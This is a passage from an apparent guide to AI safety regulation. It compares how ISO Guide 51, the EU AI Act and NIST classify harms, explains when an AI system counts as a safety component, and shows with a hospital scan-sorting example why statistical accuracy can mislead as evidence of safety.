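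Under the ISO approach, an organisation may still adopt the protection of people as one of its objectives. A note to the definition allows this by explaining that objectives can have different aspects and categories and can apply at different levels. According to the OECD's summary, ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, also has an annex of common AI-related objectives, including safety, privacy and fairness. If the hospital adopts the objective "no patient suffers injury because of the ranking", it will look for the same injuries under ISO 31000 as under the AI Act.

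The reply shows that the two approaches are compatible, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Under ISO 31000 the organisation chooses its objectives and can give the budget more weight than the patients, whereas the AI Act doesn't let the maker choose whether to protect patients. prEN 18228 seems to accept the criticism, because it states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" and mentions ISO 31000 only in an informative annex.

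*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical compromise in its machine-readable vocabulary for documenting AI risks. The vocabulary separates a *consequence*, which affects objectives, from an *impact*, which affects individuals, groups, society or the environment. If the tool ranks an urgent scan too low, the consequence may be that the hospital misses its target for reading times, and the impact may be that a patient suffers brain damage. A hospital that already uses ISO 31000 can keep its risk register and add a column for impacts, but it has to fill in that column even when the consequence for the hospital is trivial.

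### Borderline cases

**Psychological harm.** Suppose the tool wrongly marks a healthy patient's scan as urgent, and the scare leaves the patient with an anxiety disorder that prevents them from working. The disorder is probably a safety harm under Guide 51, because it damages health. The 1999 edition used the phrase "physical injury", but the current one omits "physical". The disorder would also count as serious harm to health under the Commission's draft, which includes psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities. NIST lists psychological safety in its chart of harms.

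The two hours of fear are harder to classify. Guide 51 contains no rule on distress without illness. Recital 5 of the AI Act mentions psychological harm, but a recital creates no duty, and the draft European standard requires damage to health or interference with a right. The new Product Liability Directive compensates damage to psychological health only if it is "medically recognised". An assessor could reasonably apply the same threshold to safety harms and record milder distress separately.

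Suppose a city's AI system wrongly refuses a parent housing benefit. Under Guide 51, this is probably not harm, because the refusal itself injures nobody and damages no property. An illness caused by living in an unheated flat as a result would be harm. NIST classes the refusal as harm to a person's economic opportunity, which is separate from safety.

Under the AI Act, the refusal is a rights harm if, for example, the system rejects people because of their ethnicity. It is less clear whether a random error that affects one parent counts. In its draft, the European Commission gives a wrongly denied loan as an example of indirect harm, but it also limits reportable breaches of rights to large-scale ones, which a single refused loan is not. Whether or not the maker must report such errors, Article 9 still requires it to consider them where they threaten a fundamental right.

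**Loss of privacy.** Suppose an engineer at the company opens 40 patients' scans without permission, and no patient ever finds out. Under Guide 51, this is not a harm. ISO and IEC treat privacy as a separate characteristic of trustworthiness. So does NIST, whose list of harms includes damage to civil liberties and rights. Under the AI Act, the engineer's access is a harm to the patients' rights. prEN 18228 uses almost the same case to explain that an act can interfere with a person's right even if the person suffers no detriment and is unaware of it. It is unclear whether a breach affecting 40 patients is "large scale", and so reportable, because the Commission's draft gives no number.

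**Damage to data.** Suppose a fault deletes 200 old scans. Guide 51 doesn't specify whether "property" includes data. TR 24028 defines a threat as something that may result in harm to "systems, organizations or individuals", but its definition of harm doesn't mention systems or organisations. In the NIST framework, lost data can harm an organisation, but it is unclear whether the loss also counts as damage to property, and so as a safety harm.

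prEN 18228 lists data as an example of property, so the loss of data counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. If the hospital restores the 200 scans from a backup within an hour, there may be no harm. If the scans are gone and a surgeon needs one to see whether a tumour has grown, the loss threatens a patient's health. An assessor should therefore record what the lost data was for as well as how much was lost.

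### The dispute over product safety law and fundamental rights

Legal scholars disagree about whether a law modelled on product safety can protect fundamental rights, even if it lists them among the harms that count. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the Act combines two traditions of EU law and can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them. They trace the difficulties to the gap between fast technology and slow law, the way regulators frame a problem, and the habits of existing institutions. They also compare the Act to a medley that may deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

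Product rules specify in advance what a manufacturer must do, and they have mostly relied on quantities that are easy to measure. Courts work out the content of rights afterwards, case by case, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out. A laboratory can measure whether a toy part is small enough for a child to swallow, but no comparable test shows whether a hospital's use of patient data is a justified interference with privacy, because that depends on the purpose, the alternatives and the people affected.

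Grading the severity of a rights violation is a related problem. The Charter contains fifty rights, and *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) notes that courts usually judge how severe a violation is. The article reports that the European standards bodies were reluctant to set thresholds because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. It recommends that the Commission define levels of severity and work with civil society on limits. The draft standard prEN 18228 has since left the acceptable level of risk to each provider, though it requires objective criteria. It also defines *absolute rights*, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, and it is hard to see what an acceptable 0.1% chance of violating such a right would mean.

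This supports another criticism, made in *The European Union's AI Act*, that the Act leaves key regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly describes accepting residual risk as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights", and notes that only a narrow class of organisations using AI must assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it.

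*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracts 87 separate requirements for providers from Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Four raters with AI backgrounds classified the requirements and found that only a minority directly addressed sources of risk specific to AI, while most concerned processes and documentation. This is only weak evidence that the Act protects rights poorly, because documentation can help a rejected applicant prove what went wrong.

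On the other side, Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, examines the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. She argues that the article's role has shifted from only making trade easier to building a regulated market that also protects fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how the Act builds on established product rules for transparency and accountability, and how legislators strengthened its references to fundamental rights. But it also gives some support to Almada and Petit's point about speed, because legislators had to add provisions to the original draft as large language models advanced.

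Prevention is probably the best argument for the product safety approach. A court can help the 40 patients only if one of them discovers the breach and sues, whereas a maker that must check for privacy risks before sale may restrict the engineer's access from the start. The Act also leaves EU data protection law in force, so patients keep their existing rights. The critics have the stronger case on how to grade violations and who should decide. A completed conformity assessment can therefore show that the maker looked for threats to rights and controlled them, but an assessor should not treat it as proof that the system violates nobody's rights.

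### Harms and frameworks compared

The AI Act lists health and safety separately but requires makers to manage risks to both, so injuries and illnesses appear below as safety harms. "Other" means that a framework recognises the harm, but not mainly as a safety matter.

| Harm | Guide 51 | AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Psychological illness | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |
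| Distress without illness | Unclear | Unclear | Harm to a person; unclear whether safety |
| Wrongful refusal of a benefit | Probably no harm unless illness or damage follows | Other, if it affects a fundamental right; unclear for a single random error | Other |
| Loss of privacy | No harm unless illness or damage follows | Other; safety in the draft European standard | Other |
| Damage to data | Unclear | Depends on the effect on health or rights | Other; unclear whether also safety |
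| Damage to physical property | Safety | Reportable if serious; unclear whether Article 9 covers it without a risk to people | Safety |
| Damage to the environment | Safety | Other, through the Charter; reportable if serious | Safety |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only through injury or damage | Reportable if serious and irreversible | Other, unless it endangers people, property or the environment |
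| The organisation's lost income or reputation | No harm | No harm in itself | Other |

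## Deciding whether an AI system is a safety component under EU law

Safety has its most direct legal effect under the AI Act through the term *safety component*. An AI system built into a lift or a gas boiler may have to meet all the high-risk requirements if it is a safety component, but normally none of them if it isn't. An assessor should decide whether the system is a safety component before testing it, because the Act sets no required level of accuracy or robustness for systems outside the high-risk class.

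### The definition before and after July 2026

The original Article 3(14) defined a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that either "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not explain what a safety function was.

The version that the European Union adopted in July 2026 keeps both kinds of safety component. The wording on failure is unchanged, but a component now fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals, a system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

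The *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, includes the new definition among the changes that narrow the high-risk class. The part of the definition about safety functions is narrower, but a system without a safety function can still qualify as a safety component because of the consequences of its failure.

### The test in order

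The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the definition to products. The Commission published them in May, so they quote the old Article 3(14), but their account of a safety function closely matches the one in the recitals of the July law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

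The guidelines will not be binding. In the section on general principles of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, so a maker that departs from them should have its reasons ready, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's note *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

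With the July amendments included, the test has four steps:

1. Does a product law listed in Annex I cover the system, either as a product in its own right or as a component of one?
2. If it is a component, does its maker intend it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property?
3. If not, would its failure or malfunction endanger health and safety?
4. Does the product law require an independent body to assess the product, and is that because of risks to health and safety?

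A component is high-risk if the answer is yes to the first question, the last question and at least one of the middle two. The middle two questions do not apply to a system that is itself a regulated product, so the new definition does not affect it.

An AI system is a product rather than a component if its maker sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act regulates it directly. A component can be a software update, an add-on or a remote service. Some product laws have their own definitions of a safety component, but the European Commission regards only the AI Act's definition as relevant here. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* points out that a maker cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into modules, because the draft guidelines treat connected AI systems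 as a whole.

An AI system's intended purpose is what its maker states in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting dangerous situations, finding worn parts that could injure someone, triggering a safe stop and supervising another safety system. Saving energy, improving comfort and handling bills are not safety functions in themselves.

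**Danger from failure.** Failure includes wrong outputs, such as missed detections and false alarms, as well as breakdowns, delays and gradual loss of performance. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the Commission gives no minimum probability. It explains endangerment as "an increase in hazard", presumably meaning an increase in risk, since a hazard in Guide 51's sense is either present or absent. It excludes purely financial loss and inconvenience.

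When classifying AI systems, the Commission treats a product as requiring outside assessment even if the law lets a maker that applies harmonised standards do without a notified body. A toy maker that lawfully assesses its own product could object that nothing "requires" an outside body, but the Commission's reading is more sensible because otherwise a maker could leave the high-risk class by choosing a different procedure. The recitals of the new EU toy law also support this reading.

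### The exclusion and its limits

New Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems from being safety components if they are used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, quality control, user assistance, service efficiency or performance optimisation. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if it fits the list in 6(1a).

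The draft guidelines, which predate both paragraphs, give the example of an AI system that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance to save fuel. If a fault could produce carbon monoxide, 6(1b) makes the system a safety component, even though saving fuel is performance optimisation, which 6(1a) would seem to exclude. A system that only schedules the heating around the family's habits remains excluded if a fault would merely leave the house cold or raise the bill.

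Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) leave it unclear how to classify a component whose failure would endanger only property. The definition in Article 3(14) includes such components, but 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose the failure of a comfort function in a gas boiler could flood the flat without hurting anyone. The maker could argue that 6(1a) excludes the function and that 6(1b) does not bring it back. An authority could reply that a function capable of causing a flood is not a "non-safety" aspect, or that "safety" in 6(1b) includes the safety of property, as in Article 3(14). Both readings are plausible, so an assessor should record which one the classification relies on.

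Article 6(1c) limits the last step of the test. An outside assessment does not make a product's AI system high-risk if the product needs that assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The definition also matters for Annex III, which lists safety components in critical infrastructure such as the supply of water and electricity. These components are high-risk whether or not they require outside assessment. The recitals exclude infrastructure components used solely for cybersecurity, but the Commission does not extend that exclusion to products. Cybersecurity software in a lift could therefore be a safety component if its failure endangered passengers.

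### Four cases

| System | Product law | Safety function | Danger from failure | Outside assessment for health and safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that stops a robot arm when a person is near | Machinery | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's reading | High-risk, with duties set by machinery law |
| Predictive-maintenance tool for lifts | Lifts | Yes, if it looks for wear in safety-related parts | Depends on the inspections that remain | Yes | High-risk if it has a safety function or its failure is dangerous |
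| Comfort setting in a connected thermostat | Radio equipment | No | Usually no | Probably not | Not high-risk |
| Scan-sorting tool sold as a medical device | Medical devices | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if its class needs a notified body | High-risk |

The robot sensor is the clearest case, and the Commission uses almost the same example. Other AI in the same robot needs its own analysis. Software that decides which box the arm picks up first has no safety function. However, it may qualify as a safety component if it also controls the arm's speed and a fault could make the arm strike someone.

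The lift tool is harder to classify. Suppose technicians check a lift's ropes every three months and the tool estimates wear between visits. It has a safety function if the maker intends it to find dangerously worn ropes. But if the maker sells it only to predict when the door motor will need replacing, it probably has no safety function, and a missed warning would only put the lift out of service.

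Now suppose the maker advertises the rope tool only as a way to reduce downtime, and the building's owner responds by cutting rope inspections to once a year. If the tool fails to warn of a worn rope, the rope could stay in use for up to a year, whereas the earlier inspections would have found it within three months. The tool's failure is now dangerous, although the software is the same. The draft guidelines refer to reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, so the assessor should ask whether the maker could have expected owners to cut back on inspections.

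A thermostat that learns a household's routine normally fails the test at the second and third steps. The Commission accepts that a thermostat can be a safety component if a fault could do more than cause discomfort, for instance by switching off a frail person's heating in winter. But even a thermostat whose failure could cause such harm may not be high-risk, because EU radio equipment law lets the maker assess its safety without a notified body. If the only outside assessment concerns the radio signal, Article 6(1c) keeps the thermostat out of the high-risk class unless another law in Annex I requires more.

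The scan tool is probably itself a medical device, because it is software that uses patients' images to influence how quickly they are diagnosed. EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnostic decisions. If that requirement applies here, the tool is high-risk whether or not it is a safety component.

Suppose the company instead sold the same software as part of a scanner and described it as a way to use radiologists' time efficiently. A missed urgent scan counts as a malfunction, and the one delay a year in the earlier example puts a patient in danger, so 6(1b) would apply despite the company's description.

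### The dispute over the narrower definition

Legislators gave two reasons for the change. Makers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified as safety components, and this uncertainty could bring systems into the high-risk class that did not warrant its duties. The second reason is persuasive for ordinary connected appliances, since it would be hard to justify a full risk management system and detailed technical documentation for a thermostat whose worst realistic failure is leaving a room cold.

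The main weakness is that the provider decides what its system is for. The European Commission acknowledges this when it compares the two parts of the definition, rating the provider's control as high over whether a system has a safety function and lower over whether its failure would cause danger. Sales materials limit that control somewhat, because a provider that advertises fewer accidents can hardly deny that it intends to prevent them.

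The test of danger from failure works well for systems that introduce a new danger, such as a lane assistant that might steer a car off the road, but less well for systems that only reduce an existing danger. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. In their hypothetical example, an AI system that should brake a forklift before a collision fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. They warn that any further narrowing of the definition of a safety component could leave such braking systems outside the high-risk class.

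Under the present definition, the forklift's AI brake is a safety component because its maker intends it to prevent collisions. If the maker instead sold it as "driver assistance" and never mentioned safety, it could argue that a failure does not increase the risk, because the driver would be no worse off than in an ordinary forklift. The best reply is that drivers come to rely on the brake and pay less attention, which makes a failure more dangerous than having no AI. Proving this requires evidence about how drivers behave, which a maker that wants to stay outside the high-risk class has little reason to collect.

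Article 6(1a) helps a little because it excludes only systems "solely used" for non-safety aspects, which seems to refer to actual use and not just to the maker's description. However, a system that falls outside the exclusion is not automatically a safety component. If a maker denies any safety purpose, the assessor should therefore focus on the third step and compare how people work when the system fails with how they worked before they had it.

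### The move to sector rules

The requirements for a high-risk component may be in another law, depending on which section of Annex I covers the product. The AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside product law, to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and product law has to incorporate the rest.

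The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The robot sensor is still classified under Article 6(1), but the EU's Machinery Regulation will set its maker's duties. The Commission must add rules to that regulation reflecting the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

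It is unclear whether Article 6(1a) to 6(1c) applies to Section B products, because the amended Act lists only Article 6(1) among the provisions that do. The list also omits the definitions in Article 3, although nobody can apply 6(1) without them. A court would probably use the new paragraphs to interpret 6(1) for machinery too, but a maker that relies on the exclusion cannot be sure of this.

Ståhl and Romani object that the move replaces clear, directly applicable requirements with rules that the Commission has yet to write. They also argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their concern about what the rules will contain is reasonable, but the move did not remove any requirements already in force. The requirements for Section A products also start on 2 August 2028, so if the Commission finishes on time, the rules for sensors in robots and those for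 sensors in lifts will take effect on the same day. If it is late, the AI Act's requirements will not cover machinery in the meantime.

New Article 2(13) gives more limited relief to products that remain in Section A. It lets the Commission limit requirements, such as those on risk management, data and documentation, where product law protects people equally well. The Commission must specify which systems and requirements this covers, and under what conditions, by 2 August 2027. A maker may not decide for itself that product law protects people equally well, so until then it should plan for the full set of requirements.

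### Medical devices

Medical devices are still in Section A, so the scan tool's position has not changed. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes the revision of the EU's medical device laws as the next main forum for settling how those laws fit with the AI Act. *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026) records that the Commission proposed this revision on 16 December 2025 and that it would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported comments by Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD that device law would take precedence and the AI requirements would effectively move into it.

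The European Parliament had wanted to act sooner, and a large majority voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The Council wanted to keep both sets of duties in parallel, and MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed in the Digital Omnibus.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move with the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. Its maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association claims that a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". The objection to proving the same thing twice is fair, but the AI Act already allows a single assessment. The Act also addresses risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, which a general check of clinical performance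 could miss.

The revision is still going through the legislative process. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI could create safety gaps. The association's members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. Fewer checks could also affect classification. If the final law let the scan tool's maker assess the tool without any outside body, the tool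 would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous a wrong ranking might be. It could still be high-risk under Annex III, which includes systems for emergency patient triage.

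## Measuring accuracy and what it shows about safety

If the scan tool is high-risk, its maker has to show that it is accurate enough. *Accuracy* has several meanings in the documents that may apply, and one tool can be more accurate than another in one sense and less accurate in a different one. To use an accuracy figure as evidence of safety, an assessor has to know which errors it counts and how they affect patients.

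### The meanings of accuracy

ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines accuracy as how close results are to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The definition suits measurements best, such as an estimate of how many millilitres of blood have leaked into the brain. If a tool only answers "urgent" or "not urgent", its answer is close to the true value only when it is right.

The words "accepted as being true" matter in medicine, where testers often don't know the truth and use a specialist's report instead. If the specialist overlooks a small bleed and the tool finds it, the testers count the tool's correct finding as a false alarm.

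NIST quotes the ISO/IEC definition but places accuracy under "valid and reliable". Validation requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so a high score on a different task proves little. NIST asks testers to consider false positive and false negative rates, how well people and the AI perform together, and whether the results hold outside the training conditions. It recommends that they use realistic test sets, document their methods and, where useful, report results for separate segments of the data. It also asks them to consider that some failures cause more harm than others, but gives no method for weighing them.

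Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The maker must declare the level of accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the technical documentation must also justify the choice of metrics and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the relevant groups of people.

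The missing definition of accuracy is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's harmonised standards. For these standards, accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission distinguishes this from *statistical accuracy*, which it describes as one of several possible metrics. In machine learning, statistical accuracy is the share of answers that are correct.

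In 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the draft Act for relying on accuracy metrics. It warned that a cancer test could have high accuracy and still miss a fatal number of cases. It now says the Commission's request addresses the problem.

The Commission uses "accuracy" in a sense very close to the Act's definition of "performance", which also depends on the system's intended purpose. The Commission's request is addressed to the standards bodies and does not bind courts. But under the request, if a harmonised standard defines a term that the Act leaves undefined, the definition must not contradict the legislators' intent. A standard that defined accuracy as only the share of correct answers would probably break that rule.

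### The unfinished standards

The European Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on the accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its requirements and guidance will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set an accuracy figure for hospital scans.

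Older documents can give the wrong part numbers for the 18229 series. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected part 2 to cover accuracy, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg status list from July, assigns part 2 to transparency.

CEN/CENELEC has already drafted a more specific standard for software that interprets images. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, prEN 18281) describes its metrics as measurements at one point in time under defined test conditions. The choice and weighting of metrics should reflect the intended use and the potential consequences of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the difficult value judgements to makers. An assessor would then have to judge the maker's reasons as well as its figures.

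### Two tools compared

Suppose two companies each offer the hospital a scan tool, and the hospital tests both on its 10,000 scans, of which 100 are urgent. All figures for these tools are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans found | 70 | 95 | 0 |
| Urgent scans missed | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 70 | 295 | 0 |
| Total errors | 100 | 300 | 100 |
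| Statistical accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

Tool A has the higher statistical accuracy, but a tool that marked every scan as not urgent would also have higher accuracy than the other tool, because 99% of the scans are not urgent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a real example of the same problem, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well.

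B is the more accurate tool in the Commission's sense if its task is to find urgent scans. The maker of A could print "99.0% accurate" in its instructions, and the figure would be correct, but the maker would struggle to justify the choice of metric in its technical documentation.

### The cost of each error

Statistical accuracy gives a missed scan and a false alarm the same weight. To weigh them differently, let one missed urgent scan cost *w* times as much as one false alarm. Without a tool, the hospital has 15 late readings a year and no false alarms. If every scan that a tool misses is also read too late, the total costs are:

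- Tool A: 30*w* + 70
- Tool B: 5*w* + 295
- No tool: 15*w*

B is better than A when its total, 5*w* + 295, is less than A's total, 30*w* + 70. This is true when *w* is above 9.

B has a lower weighted error total than no tool if 5*w* + 295 < 15*w*, so *w* must be above 29.5. A would need 30*w* + 70 < 15*w*, which is impossible for any positive *w*. A, the more accurate tool, is therefore worse than the existing queue however the hospital weighs the errors. If *w* is 20, B is better than A but still worse than the existing queue, so the hospital should buy neither.

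Choosing *w* is a value judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor means assuming that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. The calculation above makes the judgement easier because the hospital does not need an exact value. It only has to decide whether a late reading is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

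Sometimes the hospital can count both errors as the same harm, a late reading. A false alarm moves a scan ahead of others that may need attention sooner. If one false alarm in 200 delays the reading of an urgent scan, *w* is 200. B's 295 false alarms would then cause about 1.5 late readings, and its 5 missed scans would bring the total to 6.5, compared with 15 today.

The assumption that every missed scan is read too late is pessimistic. It fits a hospital where staff rely on the tool and stop checking the rest of the queue. If radiologists instead read the unflagged scans as promptly as they do now, only about 15% of the missed scans would be late, or 4.5 a year for A and 0.75 for B. A would then be better than no tool when *w* is above about 6.7, and B would be better than A only when *w* is above 60. How people use the tools can therefore change which one is better, even if their accuracy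 stays the same.

Research on real hospitals also suggests that a tool's effect depends on how it is used. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 38 studies in which tools that reordered the queue cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while tools that only sent notifications cut them by 7.6%. The review lists as an open question how to handle urgent scans that a tool wrongly moves down the queue. Without evidence on what staff do with unflagged scans, an assessor should use the pessimistic assumption.

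### Other metrics and their hidden weights

The draft CEN/CENELEC standard requires evaluators to correct for imbalance when their test data contain many more cases of one kind than another. One permitted method is *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of urgent scans that the system flags and the share of other scans that it correctly doesn't flag. Another common score, *F1*, combines *recall* (the share of urgent scans flagged) with *precision* (the share of flagged scans that are urgent).

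| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | 24% | Undefined, as there are no alarms |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.6% | 96.0% | 50% |

Both scores show that the tool that flags nothing performs badly, but they rank the other two differently. F1 is higher for A because most of B's alarms are false. Balanced accuracy is higher for B because it gives one missed urgent scan the same weight as 99 false alarms. That weighting reflects the hospital's 99 non-urgent scans for each urgent one, not the harm to patients. In a clinic where half the scans were urgent, the same formula would weigh the two errors equally.

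Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that such choices are easier to see with separate metrics than with a combined score. The simplest way to follow this advice is to publish the four counts behind the scores (urgent scans found, urgent scans missed, false alarms and correct dismissals), so that a hospital can apply its own *w*.

False alarms can also hurt people. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an approved tool that looks for unexpected blood clots in the lungs. At 95% accuracy, in a hospital where 3% of patients have such clots, 63% of the tool's alarms are false. These false alarms could lead to extra scans and unnecessary blood thinners.

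*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that for rare events, the number of alerts and the workload they create be reported. Tool B would raise 390 alerts a year, or about one a day. A radiology department could probably manage that, even though three in four would be false.

B's statistical accuracy is calculated from 10,000 scans and is precise to within about 0.3 percentage points. Its recall is calculated from only 100 urgent scans, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 2% to 11%. If B missed 11 urgent scans a year, it would be better than having no tool only when *w* was above about 74, compared with 29.5 in the original calculation.

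### A scan-sorting tool in Geneva

In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) tested Aidoc, a commercial product much like the invented tool. Aidoc looks for bleeding in the brain and normally alerts radiologists to suspicious scans. Over three months, they ran it on consecutive emergency head scans of adults with suspected bleeding at Geneva University Hospitals, with the alerts and sorting switched off and the results hidden from the doctors. They then compared the findings of the software and of the on-call residents, who are doctors training as radiologists, with the final reports of senior radiologists.

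Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed bleeding. The software missed 53 of these and raised 101 false alarms, so it was right on 92.8% of all scans but missed 16% of those with bleeding. The residents missed 12 of the 331. Most of the software's misses were small or thin bleeds, including 19 recent bleeds between the brain and the skull that were only 2 to 5 millimetres thick. It found 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding, but only 69.2% of those with bleeding at a single site.

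The residents made fewer errors of both kinds, so no value of *w* would put the software ahead of them. However, the comparison may favour the residents, because the senior radiologists checked the residents' reports before writing the final ones and never saw the software's results. The software flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed, so it might still be useful as a second check. Measuring people and AI together, as NIST requests, would reveal this kind of result.

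Pedrini and colleagues could not measure harm, because the software did not influence treatment and some of the smallest bleeds may not have needed urgent care. Their results show many errors of the dangerous kind that the headline figure does not reveal, but they do not show how many patients those errors would have injured.

### A fracture detector in Taipei

Accuracy was even less informative in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a system on emergency chest X-rays at a hospital in Taipei for three months, again without showing the results to the treating doctors. Among 20,908 cases, it missed 148 of 579 reported rib fractures and raised 1,357 false alarms. Its accuracy was also 92.8%, but a system that flagged nothing would have scored 97.2%.

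The system had performed much better in an earlier test. On 262 stored images, nearly all of which showed fractures, 96.6% of its alarms were correct. In the emergency department, where fewer than 3% of cases involved a fracture, only 24.2% were. Recall also fell, from about 90% to 74.5%. This is a good reason to use realistic test sets, as NIST insists, because even if recall stays the same, a smaller share of alarms will be correct where fractures are rare.

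The study also illustrates the difference between true and accepted values. Huang and colleagues treated radiologists' reports as the truth and used a program to extract the diagnoses from them. They reviewed some cases in which the system had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention, and more detailed CT scans confirmed some of these fractures. So some of the 1,357 "false alarms" were correct, and the radiologists had missed the injury.

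### When accuracy supports a safety claim

A single accuracy figure can support a safety claim if it is high enough to limit the worst case. An accuracy of 99.9% on the hospital's 10,000 scans means 10 errors. Even if all 10 were missed urgent scans, that would be fewer than the 15 late readings today. Any accuracy above 99.85% means fewer than 15 errors on the tested scans, which supports the claim provided that a false alarm is no worse than a missed scan. At 99.0%, all 100 errors could be missed urgent scans, so the figure does not rule out a worse result than today's.

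Accuracy is also good evidence of safety if all errors have similar consequences. Suppose a program labels scans as showing the left or the right knee, and a surgeon relies on the label. Mislabeling either knee could lead to an operation on the wrong one, so the total number of errors is a reasonable guide to the danger.

For measurements, the ISO/IEC definition can connect accuracy to safety directly. Suppose surgeons operate when a bleed exceeds 30 millilitres, and an error of 2 millilitres would not change the outcome for any patient. A program that always stays within 2 millilitres of the true volume is then accurate enough for that decision. A small average error would be weaker evidence, because a few of the errors could still be very large.

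In most other cases, the assessor needs the errors broken down by type, a test set that resembles the hospital's patients and a comparison with the process that the tool replaces. The draft CEN/CENELEC standard distinguishes *intrinsic* evaluation, which scores a model on labelled data, from *extrinsic* evaluation, which measures its effect in use. For the scan tool, an extrinsic test would count late readings before and after installation. Although the Geneva and Taipei studies used real patients, they are intrinsic because nobody acted on the results.

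## Testing robustness, reliability and cybersecurity

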